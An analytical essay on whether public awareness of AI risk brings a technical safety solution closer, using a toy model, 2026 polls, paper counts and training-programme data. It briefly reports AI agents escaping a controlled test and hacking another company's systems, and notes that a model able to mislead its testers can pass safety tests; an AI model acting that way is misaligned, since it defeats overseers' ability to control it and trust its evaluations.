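# Whether public awareness of AI risk increases the chance of a technical solution

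## What is being claimed, and what the public already believes

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction. People could misuse a capable system, for instance to break into the computers that run a power grid, or the system could act against its developers' intentions. Besides encouraging general caution, many of those who warn the public hope that if enough people hear of the problem, someone will work out how to make advanced AI safe. This hope depends on several claims, some much more plausible than others.

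### The problem, and what would count as solving it

Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. An aligned system could still be dangerous, because it would also do what a criminal user intends. A technical solution to AI risk therefore means methods that would protect against both the misuse of very capable AI systems and the systems' own unwanted behaviour, and that developers could show to work before building or deploying those systems.

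The word "before" makes this a demanding standard. Suppose a safety method works on every current model, but nobody can tell whether it will work on a much stronger model until that model is running. The method may be useful, and may even work on the stronger model, but if it fails, the developers will find out too late.

Finding a solution also differs from getting companies to use it. If a university group published a method that made a model safe but doubled the cost of running it, the technical problem would be solved. The remaining problem would be commercial and political, because a company may not be willing to pay double when its competitors do not. Public awareness might greatly increase adoption without helping discovery. So evidence that public pressure makes companies behave better doesn't, on its own, show that pressure brings a solution closer.

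### Whose awareness, and of what kind

Public awareness means how many people outside the field have heard of AI risk, understand the argument for it and believe that argument. Someone can hear that AI might end humanity without knowing why anybody expects it, or understand the argument and reject it. A person who accepts the argument may still care more about other things, such as paying rent. Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, as distinct from what the person answers when a pollster brings it up.

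It also matters who becomes aware. Members of the general public can vote, protest, donate or refuse a product, but very few of them can do alignment research. Officials control budgets and write rules. Machine-learning researchers, who design and train AI systems, can change what they work on. These audiences also need different kinds of awareness. A researcher who is alarmed but misunderstands the problem will probably not help much, whereas a voter with a hazy picture of the technology can still affect an election if they care enough about the issue for it to decide their vote.

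Outreach is an effort to inform or persuade people outside the field. Mass outreach is aimed at the general public, while targeted outreach is aimed at a particular group, such as officials or researchers. Some campaigners also do movement building, which means organising people who share a concern to act together through membership, protest, lobbying or voting.

### The chain of claims

The case for raising awareness runs through four routes:

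- **Researchers.** People with the right skills hear about the problem and start to work on it.
- **Money.** Governments, foundations and private donors pay for more safety research.
- **Pressure for fixes.** Customers, voters and regulators make it costly for frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time) to neglect safety, and the companies respond by putting staff and computers on it.
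- **Time.** Public concern leads to rules, pauses or more cautious investment, so that dangerous systems arrive later than they otherwise would.

More researchers, money and pressure should increase effective research effort, which is research measured by how much it advances the problem, not by headcount, papers or spending. Delay gives the field more years at the same yearly effort. Both raise the chance that a solution exists by the time the world needs one.

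Each route can fail at an intermediate step. New money may go to scientists who relabel the research they were already doing in the terms of a newly fashionable field, so that spending on safety rises but effective effort does not. New researchers may be people who would have come anyway, because a frightening accident or a good salary had already caught their attention. The counterfactual effect of outreach, meaning the change that would not have happened without it, can therefore be much smaller than the change an observer sees.

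Warnings can also do damage in at least four ways. The first is acceleration. People who hear that a technology could overpower humanity also learn that it is very powerful, and some of them will want to own it. This is an attention hazard, the danger that a warning leads someone to build or misuse the thing it describes. Dilution happens when newcomers and new money spread the field thin, for instance because experienced researchers spend their days supervising beginners. Distraction moves attention away from the hard technical core and toward AI problems that are easier to picture or campaign on. Backlash occurs if people reject the message because they dislike the messengers, or if one political party opposes the issue because the other has adopted it. Acceleration shortens the time available, dilution and distraction reduce effective effort, and backlash could reduce both.

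### A small model of effort and time

A toy model illustrates how gains in effort trade off against lost time. Its percentages are not forecasts.

The model assumes that a technical solution needs *W* units of work. Nobody knows even the order of magnitude of *W*, so the model spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000. This gives a one-third chance each that the problem takes between 1 and 10 units, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who has written on problems of unknown difficulty, has argued for a starting assumption of this kind. It is attractive because it doesn't require us to know whether the problem is easy or hard.

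If the field supplies *r* units of effective effort a year for *T* years, it completes *rT* units of work, and it succeeds if *W* is no larger than that. For *rT* between 1 and 1,000 the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{\ln(rT)}{\ln(1000)}.$$

Take an effort of 10 units a year and a period of 3 years. The field completes 30 units, and the chance of success is 3.40/6.91, or about 49%. Some variations:

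| Change from the starting case | Work completed | Chance of success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*r* = 10, *T* = 3) | 30 | 49.2% | – |
| Twice the effort, or twice the time | 60 | 59.3% | +10.0 points |
| Ten times the effort | 300 | 82.6% | +33.3 points |
| 20% more effort | 36 | 51.9% | +2.6 points |
| 20% more effort, 10% less time | 32.4 | 50.4% | +1.1 points |
| 20% more effort, 16.7% less time | 30 | 49.2% | 0 |

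Doubling the effort always adds ten points, whether from 10 units to 20 or from 100 to 200. Two extra units a year therefore help a small field much more than a large one, and a campaign that recruits a fixed number of good researchers raises the odds less as the field grows.

The bottom row of the table matters most for the argument about outreach. Even an impressive campaign that raises effective effort by a fifth gains nothing if it also brings dangerous systems forward by a sixth of the remaining time, which is six months if three years remain. This break-even point doesn't depend on the logarithmic assumption, because it is the same for any curve that rises with *rT*, the product of effort and time. But the size of the gains depends heavily on the assumed range of *W*. If *W* could lie anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000, a doubling would add five points instead of ten.

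The model treats 30 units of work in one year as equal to 10 units a year for three years, although some research steps have to wait for the results of others. To the extent that they do, time is worth more than extra effort, and losing less than six months would wipe out the gain. On the other hand, the model also ignores when the work is done, and a year of work on systems close to the dangerous ones may teach researchers more than an earlier year spent on weak ones.

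The model also assumes that a solution exists, since it gives no weight to values of *W* above 1,000. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that no solution exists should multiply every percentage by 0.7, which reduces the gain from a doubling to seven percentage points. The model also uses a known deadline, although nobody knows the real one. It covers only the discovery of a solution, so a campaign that persuaded every frontier developer to adopt an existing method would count as having no effect.

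### Why specialists long avoided mass outreach

In 2017 most people who worked on AI safety thought that outreach would fail a test of this sort. Freitas-Groff's *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* reports the replies he received when he asked on his blog whether safety efforts should include public outreach. He wrote that the predominant view was that only research was useful for the time being, and that even outreach to elites should wait.

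His correspondents had several reasons. Nobody knew how to program a safe AI, so campaigners could not say what a law should require. Regulation might also constrain conscientious developers and leave AI development to others, much as industries move to countries with laxer rules. And the problems lay almost entirely in the future, so working on AI safety was like working on climate change in 1900. Autonomous weapons were the one issue that already seemed ready for a campaign, but a recent essay had persuaded Freitas-Groff that the weapons' overall effect was more ambiguous than he had believed.

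He was only partly convinced. He thought that coordination among the main developers, or rules on existing weapons, might create mechanisms that would be useful later. He also doubted that outreach had to polarise people and expected only confrontational outreach to do so, though he offered no data for this. He conceded that outreach about superintelligence itself (AI far more capable than any human) might not help.

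The comparison with 1900 has aged worst. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The complaint that there is nothing to ask for is also weaker now, because proposals such as independent safety standards are concrete enough for pollsters to ask the public about. But campaigners still can't name a technical fix and demand that companies install it. President Trump now shares the worry, raised earlier in blogs, about handing the lead to others. He opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, as the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported.

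### What Americans believed in autumn 2026

By September 2026, the public was already hearing about AI risk, so the argument over whether to tell them was somewhat out of date. That month, a researcher at Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 American adults, conducted over the four days ending on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown (reported by The Straits Times).

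So most people have heard. What they believe is harder to pin down, because it depends so much on the question. The highest share in a group of 2026 polls about threats to humanity as a whole comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the lowest from Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, on a survey for the magazine The Argument. In between are a Politico poll that the London firm Public First conducted, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarised, and a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). (The dates and sample for Quinnipiac come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, a partisan outlet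 reprinting agency copy. Those for the ABC poll come from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint with a note on method.)

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
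| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, in ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults (half of them for some questions) | A high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |

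The polls suggest that roughly a third of Americans firmly believe in AI risk, and that about as many again are uneasy. The three-quarters in the top row includes people who are only "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen, which takes little conviction. The stronger answers are much closer together. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned. In the Politico poll, 37% called the risk significant or thought the outcome almost certain (17% chose "almost certain"). The lower rows show 33% and 27%. The estimate of a third is rough because the polls asked different questions of different samples.

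In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that polls on AI policy, found that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's figure for concern was about the same three years later. The polls differ in wording and population, so the two numbers aren't good evidence of a small decline, but there is no sign of a large increase in concern either.

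The gap between the parties does seem to have widened. In 2023 Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answer, 75% and 78%. In the October 2026 poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. ABC News noted that Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", which may have made his supporters less worried, though the polls can't establish that. Even so, the pattern should trouble anyone who hopes, as Freitas-Groff did, that careful outreach need not polarise people.

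None of the questions in the table tests how well people understand AI risk. Someone who tells a pollster that extinction is likely may not know why deception, for instance, is a main part of the alignment problem. A system that can mislead its testers can pass a safety test without being safe. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether people had followed the news, which is a poor guide to whether they understand points like this.

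The public also pictures the danger differently from an alignment researcher. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Still, most Americans in a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When given a list of risks in the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, both far above the figure for extinction. One person in the Los Angeles Times article, a truck driver from Minnesota, worried most about his own job and mentioned the film *Terminator* when discussing the risk of losing control of AI.

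These concerns are reasonable, since misuse is part of AI risk and the hacking had already happened. But they affect what the public is likely to demand. People who mainly fear criminals with AI tools may demand prosecutions and restrictions on access, and people who fear for their jobs may demand help for workers. Officials could meet all of these demands without making any progress on alignment.

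Polls show broad agreement that AI is developing too fast, at least when the question is general. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which the Los Angeles Times published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, leaving about a third undecided. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

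Support for an outright halt depends on the options a poll offers. Quinnipiac gave respondents four choices, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing development for its benefits; 48% chose the pause and 31% wanted to continue. The CBS result was closer to Quinnipiac's, with Americans wanting slower development but not a stop.

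Public opposition is stronger when pollsters explain what the companies are trying to build. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026, defining superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

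Then there is salience, where the picture changes completely. In the survey for The Argument 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters expected extinction and did not rank AI that high. By subtraction, only about 2% of voters did both. That leaves around 4% who ranked AI high without thinking extinction likely, so most of the few people who cared a lot about AI as a political issue probably had something else in mind, perhaps their work. (The published figures are rounded, so both of these are approximate.)

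The survey ended in early June, before OpenAI's disclosure and the September warnings, and AI may rank higher now. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then turn very quickly. He points to abortion, where polling gave little hint beforehand of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans. The survey slightly supports his view, since voters opposed a ban on automation in every industry except software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make the public care.

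If they are right, outreach probably has a modest effect on how much the public worries, because events will cause most of the worry anyway. It may have a larger effect on what people understand when the crisis comes, and therefore on whether they ask for safety research or for something else.

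## Whether awareness brings researchers to the problem

Public awareness adds researchers only if it draws in people who have the skills, or could acquire them, and who would not have come to the problem anyway. This group is much smaller than the general public.

### From hearing about the risk to working on it

A person who hears of AI risk still has to believe in it, decide to work on it, learn the skills, find a job or a grant, and produce something useful. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, took about eight years to go through these steps. In his first week of university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI risk. He studied machine learning to prepare, began safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant, and then paused his doctorate. In early 2023 he joined MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety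 researchers, and went on to found Apollo. Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, includes his story in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

Most people never come to work on the problem, and some have never heard of it. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed close to 100 AI researchers, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* (2022). The share is presumably much higher now.

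Even then, many researchers vaguely approved of safety work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, a strong majority of whom thought the field should prioritise AI safety research. That year, fewer than 1 in 100 papers at the main machine-learning conferences dealt with the subject. Some respondents may have been thinking of self-driving cars or medical software, since academics often took "AI safety" to mean this when Hobbhahn raised it with them.

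Hobbhahn did this a lot. As a doctoral student in Tübingen he had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety, mostly with other doctoral students, and he reported on them in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). People were more open than he had expected, and many asked how they could contribute. But even those who agreed that the problem was very big, and knew what they could do about it, rarely changed what they did. Many were more interested in reframing their existing topic to sound like AI safety, which is relabelling in its purest form. (He admits to having done it himself.)

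Hobbhahn's reasons are mostly about careers. A doctoral student needs publications, and AI safety was not an established academic field, so switching to it meant risking a reputation for unserious work. Professors were the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful. Hobbhahn knows of people who entered the field because of conversations with him, but he doesn't say how many. Because this is one man's recollection of his own attempts to persuade people, it can't be used to estimate what share of those who hear the arguments go on to work on the problem. It does suggest that in 2022 the largest group of people lost were those who agreed but didn't act, and more exposure to the arguments would have done little to change that.

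By 2026 many people were getting past that point and then failing to find a place. MATS had about 2,200 people in its selection process for summer 2026, and a cohort has about 120 fellows, so roughly 1 in 18 got in. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes jobs that draw hundreds of applicants, only a few of whom have what the employer wants. Experience doesn't necessarily make entry easier. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience, who called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Some recruits end up making AI more powerful instead. In a comment under Bergal's article, MATS said it has eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities.

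If publicity brought another thousand worried students, they would mostly add to the competition for places. This could still help, because the best researchers are far more productive than the rest, and a larger pool should contain more of them. How much it helps depends on whether anyone can identify them. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a senior researcher's later assessment of 60 junior safety researchers. Of the two who turned out strongest, one had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and the other "below average". A programme that turns away 17 applicants in 18 is therefore probably already rejecting some who would become top researchers.

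### How much the research has grown

One count of published research covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to assign each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

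| Conference year | Papers on AI safety | As a share of all papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, partly because the conferences grew more than fourfold. The share of conference papers that are about safety is the better measure, and it rose about 25-fold. This share is also less affected by the missing NeurIPS papers for 2026, because it is similar at all three conferences.

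The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring classes such as truthfulness is fuzzy. An author can therefore move a paper into the safety count by rewriting its abstract in the language of AI safety, without changing the research. The count would rise if the academics Hobbhahn met did what they told him they would like to do.

The count of conference papers also leaves out much of the field's work, which appears in preprints, workshops and blog posts. Some of the growth may be research that would once have gone on a blog and now goes to a conference. The count also doesn't measure whether a paper makes catastrophe less likely. The compilers considered adding a score for this, but found that language models judged it poorly and that human judges could disagree.

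Still, a 25-fold rise seems too large to be explained by me-too abstracts alone. The rise has probably also removed one of the obstacles that Hobbhahn described, because a doctoral student who chooses AI safety today can publish at the same conferences as everyone else.

Who wrote the papers matters more for the argument about outreach. Most of the new papers came from people whom the dedicated safety organisations neither employed nor, as far as anyone can tell, paid. The compilers searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked each match. They found a connection in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. Papers without a connection rose from 4 to 804, which is about 85% of the growth. The compilers think they missed around a tenth of the affiliations, but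 correcting for that only lowers the figure to about 83%.

The staff of those organisations grew much more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the number of full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy from 100 to 500. Over the same three years, the yearly number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold.

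His numbers are rough. He listed the organisations he could find (67 active technical ones in 2025), looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess for each. Readers pointed out organisations he had missed, so the totals are probably too low. The 2025 list also includes more organisations than the 2022 list, so part of the doubling comes from better counting. He largely leaves out academics, too. In a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he said he suspected that their number had grown faster than the organisations' staff, which fits the conference count.

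In October 2026, Dewi Erwan, the founder of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, said that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full time on making AI go well. His description is looser than McAleese's, so the difference between their figures doesn't mean the field doubled in a year.

If McAleese's proportions are roughly right, whatever drew people into the field after 2022 drew them more strongly to policy and advocacy than to technical work. That may be good for the world, but it helps a technical solution less than one would expect from the total of 1,100.

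### Whether the warnings caused the growth

The share of safety papers rose most in 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. Researchers submitted those papers between September 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and open letters in March and May 2023 had brought the danger of human extinction into the headlines. Yearly counts can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the letters, because they came within about six months of each other.

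The publicity of 2023 can't explain the early growth in the share of safety papers. The share had already more than quadrupled by 2023, and researchers had finished or nearly finished that year's papers when the letters appeared. That growth started from a tiny base, though, and 5 of the 9 papers in 2019 came from the organisations that had been recruiting quietly for years.

Polls also found about as much public concern in 2026 as in 2023, while the share of safety papers rose more than fivefold. If concern among the general public were driving the research, the two should have moved more closely together. Researchers may well have become more aware of the risk in the meantime, but there seems to be no repeated survey of their awareness.

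Most of the new authors in the 2024 jump must already have been trained researchers who changed topic or described their existing work differently. Somebody who first heard of AI risk in May 2023 and then had to learn machine learning would hardly have had a paper ready by the following May. A few may have managed it, since Bergal has seen people, even some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

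Language models gave researchers a good reason to change what they worked on. Before these systems existed, a researcher who worried about a machine deceiving its testers had no machine capable of trying. Now there were plenty, and anyone with modest computing resources could study them. From 2020 to 2022 the largest topic in safety papers was adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a system fail. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, overtook it in 2023 and is now the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Tests for dangerous capabilities and studies of deception grew from almost nothing. Hobbhahn noticed the change in his conversations too, which had become much easier over about three years. He thought this was partly because AI had become good enough for people to picture the danger.

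Commercial demand probably explains another part. A company that sells a chatbot wants it to resist users who try to extract instructions for a crime, whether or not anyone there believes AI could cause human extinction. Adversarial robustness, safeguards and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) make up 783 of the papers, or about a third. Only 34 papers are on scheming and deception, and 9 are on control, which asks how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users. These two topics are closer to the worries that prompted the public warnings, but commercial customers have less reason to ask for work on them.

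Jobs and grants only partly compete with awareness as an explanation for why researchers work on AI safety. The acknowledgements of 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, far more than credit any other philanthropic funder in the count. But somebody had to persuade the donors first. If a few rich people read about AI risk and then paid for research posts, awareness did cause the research, even though very few people needed to be aware.

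80,000 Hours accepts that language models produced a surge of interest in all areas of AI, but thinks AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without active recruiting. Its main evidence is a survey of people in the field, most of whom name a recruiting project among the main influences on their careers. The survey is decent evidence about the thousand or so people in dedicated organisations, but weak evidence about the outsiders who wrote five-sixths of the safety papers in 2026.

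The arrival of language models therefore looks like the main cause of the growth in papers, though the public warnings of 2023 may also have contributed. Earlier outreach may have had a subtler effect by supplying the questions that researchers asked once they had language models to study. Without the people who had worried about deceptive machines for years, there might be no papers on deception. The counts can't test this, because they don't show what researchers would have published without those people.

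### What people in the field say brought them there

80,000 Hours bases its claim on a survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2023. The respondents were 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They were asked for the four most important influences on their careers and had no list to choose from. Many of the answers involve effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

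| Influence | Share naming it among their top four |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on AI risk | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| BlueDot's online course, under its earlier name | 2% |

Bergal's list of common answers includes no newspaper, television programme or public campaign. The people in this sample came to the problem through small groups, personal advice and long texts, nearly all of which reached a few people with an unusual interest in the subject.

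There are good reasons to treat these figures with caution. Bergal warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the recruiting organisations. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have brought its own projects to mind (60% named at least one that it was funding). Most importantly, the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, before AI risk was regularly in the news, so they can't show that news coverage fails to recruit researchers. Bergal thinks that people now more often come to AI safety directly, rather than through effective altruism.

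The 217 respondents to an earlier round of the survey, in 2020, had first met effective altruism or related ideas at a median age of 20 and in a median year of 2015. About 36% said another person had been involved. It then seems to have taken two to four years, on average, before the advisers who suggested names for the survey noticed them. If the same delay applied to people who first heard of AI risk in 2023, many would not have become visible in the field until between 2025 and 2027. So it is too early to dismiss the 2023 warnings as a source of new researchers, as opposed to existing ones who changed direction.

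There is one piece of weak evidence that mass media can lead people to take the first steps towards working on AI safety. In early 2021, AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in working on the problem. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, one of its organisers later estimated from the timing of the responses that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The data don't show how many of those viewers became researchers.

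### One course followed through

In *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot followed up everyone it had offered a place on its 2022 alignment course. It compared their application forms with what it could find out about their later careers from LinkedIn, personal websites and a January 2024 survey of former participants.

| BlueDot's 2022 cohort | People | Share of those offered a place |
|---|---|---|
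| Applications | 450 | – |
| Offered a place | 342 | 100% |
| Working on AI safety about full time at the follow-up | 123 | 36% |
| The same, minus the 18 already doing so at the start | 105 | 31% |
| Of those 105, people who had shown no interest in such a career when they applied | 20 | 6% |

(BlueDot gives the 123 as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.)

More than a third of the cohort now works on AI safety, but that share greatly overstates the course's effect. Of the 105 who entered the field, 85 had said on their application forms that they wanted to. BlueDot claims only to have helped those 85 get there sooner and do better work. Its claim to have added people to the field rests on the other 20. In the body of its article, BlueDot writes that "most of the 20" would not be in AI safety without the course, but in the conclusion it counts all 20.

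BlueDot's staff reached this judgement about the 20 by comparing their plans in January 2022 with what they did later, and by reading their survey answers. ChatGPT came out ten months after those plans, and GPT-4 a few months after that, so someone with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 had other reasons to develop one by 2024.

BlueDot offered 342 places, but in 2022 it had no reliable record of who came to the sessions or did the reading, so the 123 may include people who dropped out after the first week. But some of the 85 might have lost interest or given up without the course. If one in ten would have, that adds eight or nine to the total.

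The 6% estimate may still be about right. An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts newcomers into short research projects, estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. But both estimates rely on participants' reports to judge what they would have done otherwise, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. At BlueDot's cost of about £440 a student, 20 additional people would have cost roughly £7,500 each, which is cheap if they were in fact additional.

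More recent figures are larger but harder to interpret. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full time on AI safety. That is about 14%, well below the 36% for 2022, perhaps because recent students have had less time to find such work or because the later courses attracted less committed people. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of the 1,000 just 10% more likely to join the field, which would equal nearly 100 careers. The comparable figure from BlueDot's claim about 2022 is 20 out of 105, or 19%. BlueDot now advertises on its website that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters found no definition of such a role and no method behind the figure.

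BlueDot is more open than most training programmes. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the field, examined 17 of them, and none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. MATS, one of the most transparent, had a 46% response rate, and 30% of the former fellows who answered said they would have taken part without any stipend. They would probably have found another way into the field. For some fellows, the programme may only have sped up their progress. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 10% said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

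Even a proven effect on one person's career might not add a researcher to the field, because a fellow may get a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken. Thomas-Walters found no programme with published evidence on whether its fellows displace such candidates. This question matters most where applicants are plentiful, as they are for junior research posts. Two training organisations, Kairos and Constellation, expect around 2,000 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff McAleese counted the year before. By most accounts, the field lacks senior people who can supervise them.

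A better and fairly cheap test would compare applicants who scored just above a programme's admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups are probably about equally able and keen, so if many more of the admitted group are doing safety research eighteen months later, the programme is the likely reason. Each programme is too small to give a clear answer alone, and Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several. BlueDot could make a cruder start by looking up how many of the 108 or so applicants it turned down in 2022 now work on AI safety.

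## Whether awareness brings research money

Alignment researchers need salaries and often a lot of expensive computing time. Awareness might bring in this money through many small donations, through governments that respond to voters and lobbyists, or through a single rich donor whom someone has persuaded. So far AI safety has depended mainly on rich donors. Medical charities have a much longer record of seeking money from the public and from governments, and researchers have measured some of the results.

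### What lobbying does for disease research

In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. As University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded* explains, she recorded how many people each disease killed and what two federal agencies spent on researching it. These were the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of medical research in the world, and the Department of Defense. She measured advocacy from the tax records of disease charities and from congressional hearings at which advocates testified. Diseases with strong advocates received millions of dollars more than the others. For every $1,000 that advocates spent on lobbying, the agencies spent $25,000 more on the disease the following year, according to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research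 Funding?*

The estimated return of 25 to 1 on lobbying comes from observational data, so it doesn't establish that lobbying caused the extra funding. When a laboratory finds the gene behind a disease, for example, scientists have a stronger case for funding and patients' groups have more reason to lobby. Research funding and spending on lobbying would then both rise even if lobbying had no effect.

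Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing each of 955 rare diseases with itself in different years from 1998 to 2008. Permanent differences between diseases, such as how sympathetic the public finds the patients, therefore can't explain their result. They also controlled for deaths and the number of scientific publications on each disease.

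They found that lobbying worked through Congress. When groups lobbied more for a disease, it received more "soft earmarks", which are passages in the reports accompanying spending bills that urge the NIH to study something. The NIH then tended to spend more on that disease. The online appendix to Hegde and Sampat gives estimates of how much more it spent in the year after one additional earmark:

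| Type of NIH grant | Estimate in log units (standard error) | Approximate increase |
|---|---|---|
| All new grants | 0.054 (0.031) | 6% |
| Grants for which the NIH invited proposals on a chosen subject | 0.165 (0.060) | 18% |
| Grants that scientists proposed unprompted | 0.047 (0.043) | 5%, but possibly zero |

Doubling the lobbying for a disease was associated with about 0.17 more earmarks. Multiplying the two steps gives roughly 1% more NIH money for a doubling of lobbying. This doesn't contradict the 25-to-1 figure, because 1% of a large research budget can be many times what a small group spends on lobbyists. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect of lobbying and earmarks at 3–15% of the agency's new spending on rare diseases.

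Even when a disease is compared with itself over time, a discovery in a particular year can raise both lobbying and funding, and publication counts are an imperfect measure of discoveries. Hegde and Sampat found that lobbying was more likely to be accompanied by extra funding where the science was promising, and suggest that lobbyists may be giving officials useful information. But the same pattern would appear if the promising science had attracted the money by itself. The estimates also rest on little variation, since only about 50 organisations lobbied and lasting differences between diseases account for around 90% of the variation in their spending.

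Lobbying also differs from public awareness. Few Americans have heard of interstitial cystitis, a painful bladder condition, but its patients' association was among the roughly 50 groups that lobbied. A small organisation that knows which committee to talk to may get more research money than a well-known cause.

Such an organisation usually needs patients or their families. Best found that lung and liver cancer gained less funding than one would expect from their death tolls, probably because people blame the patients for smoking or drinking. Many pancreatic cancer patients die before they have time to lobby. The risk of extinction from AI has no patients, so it has no natural lobby.

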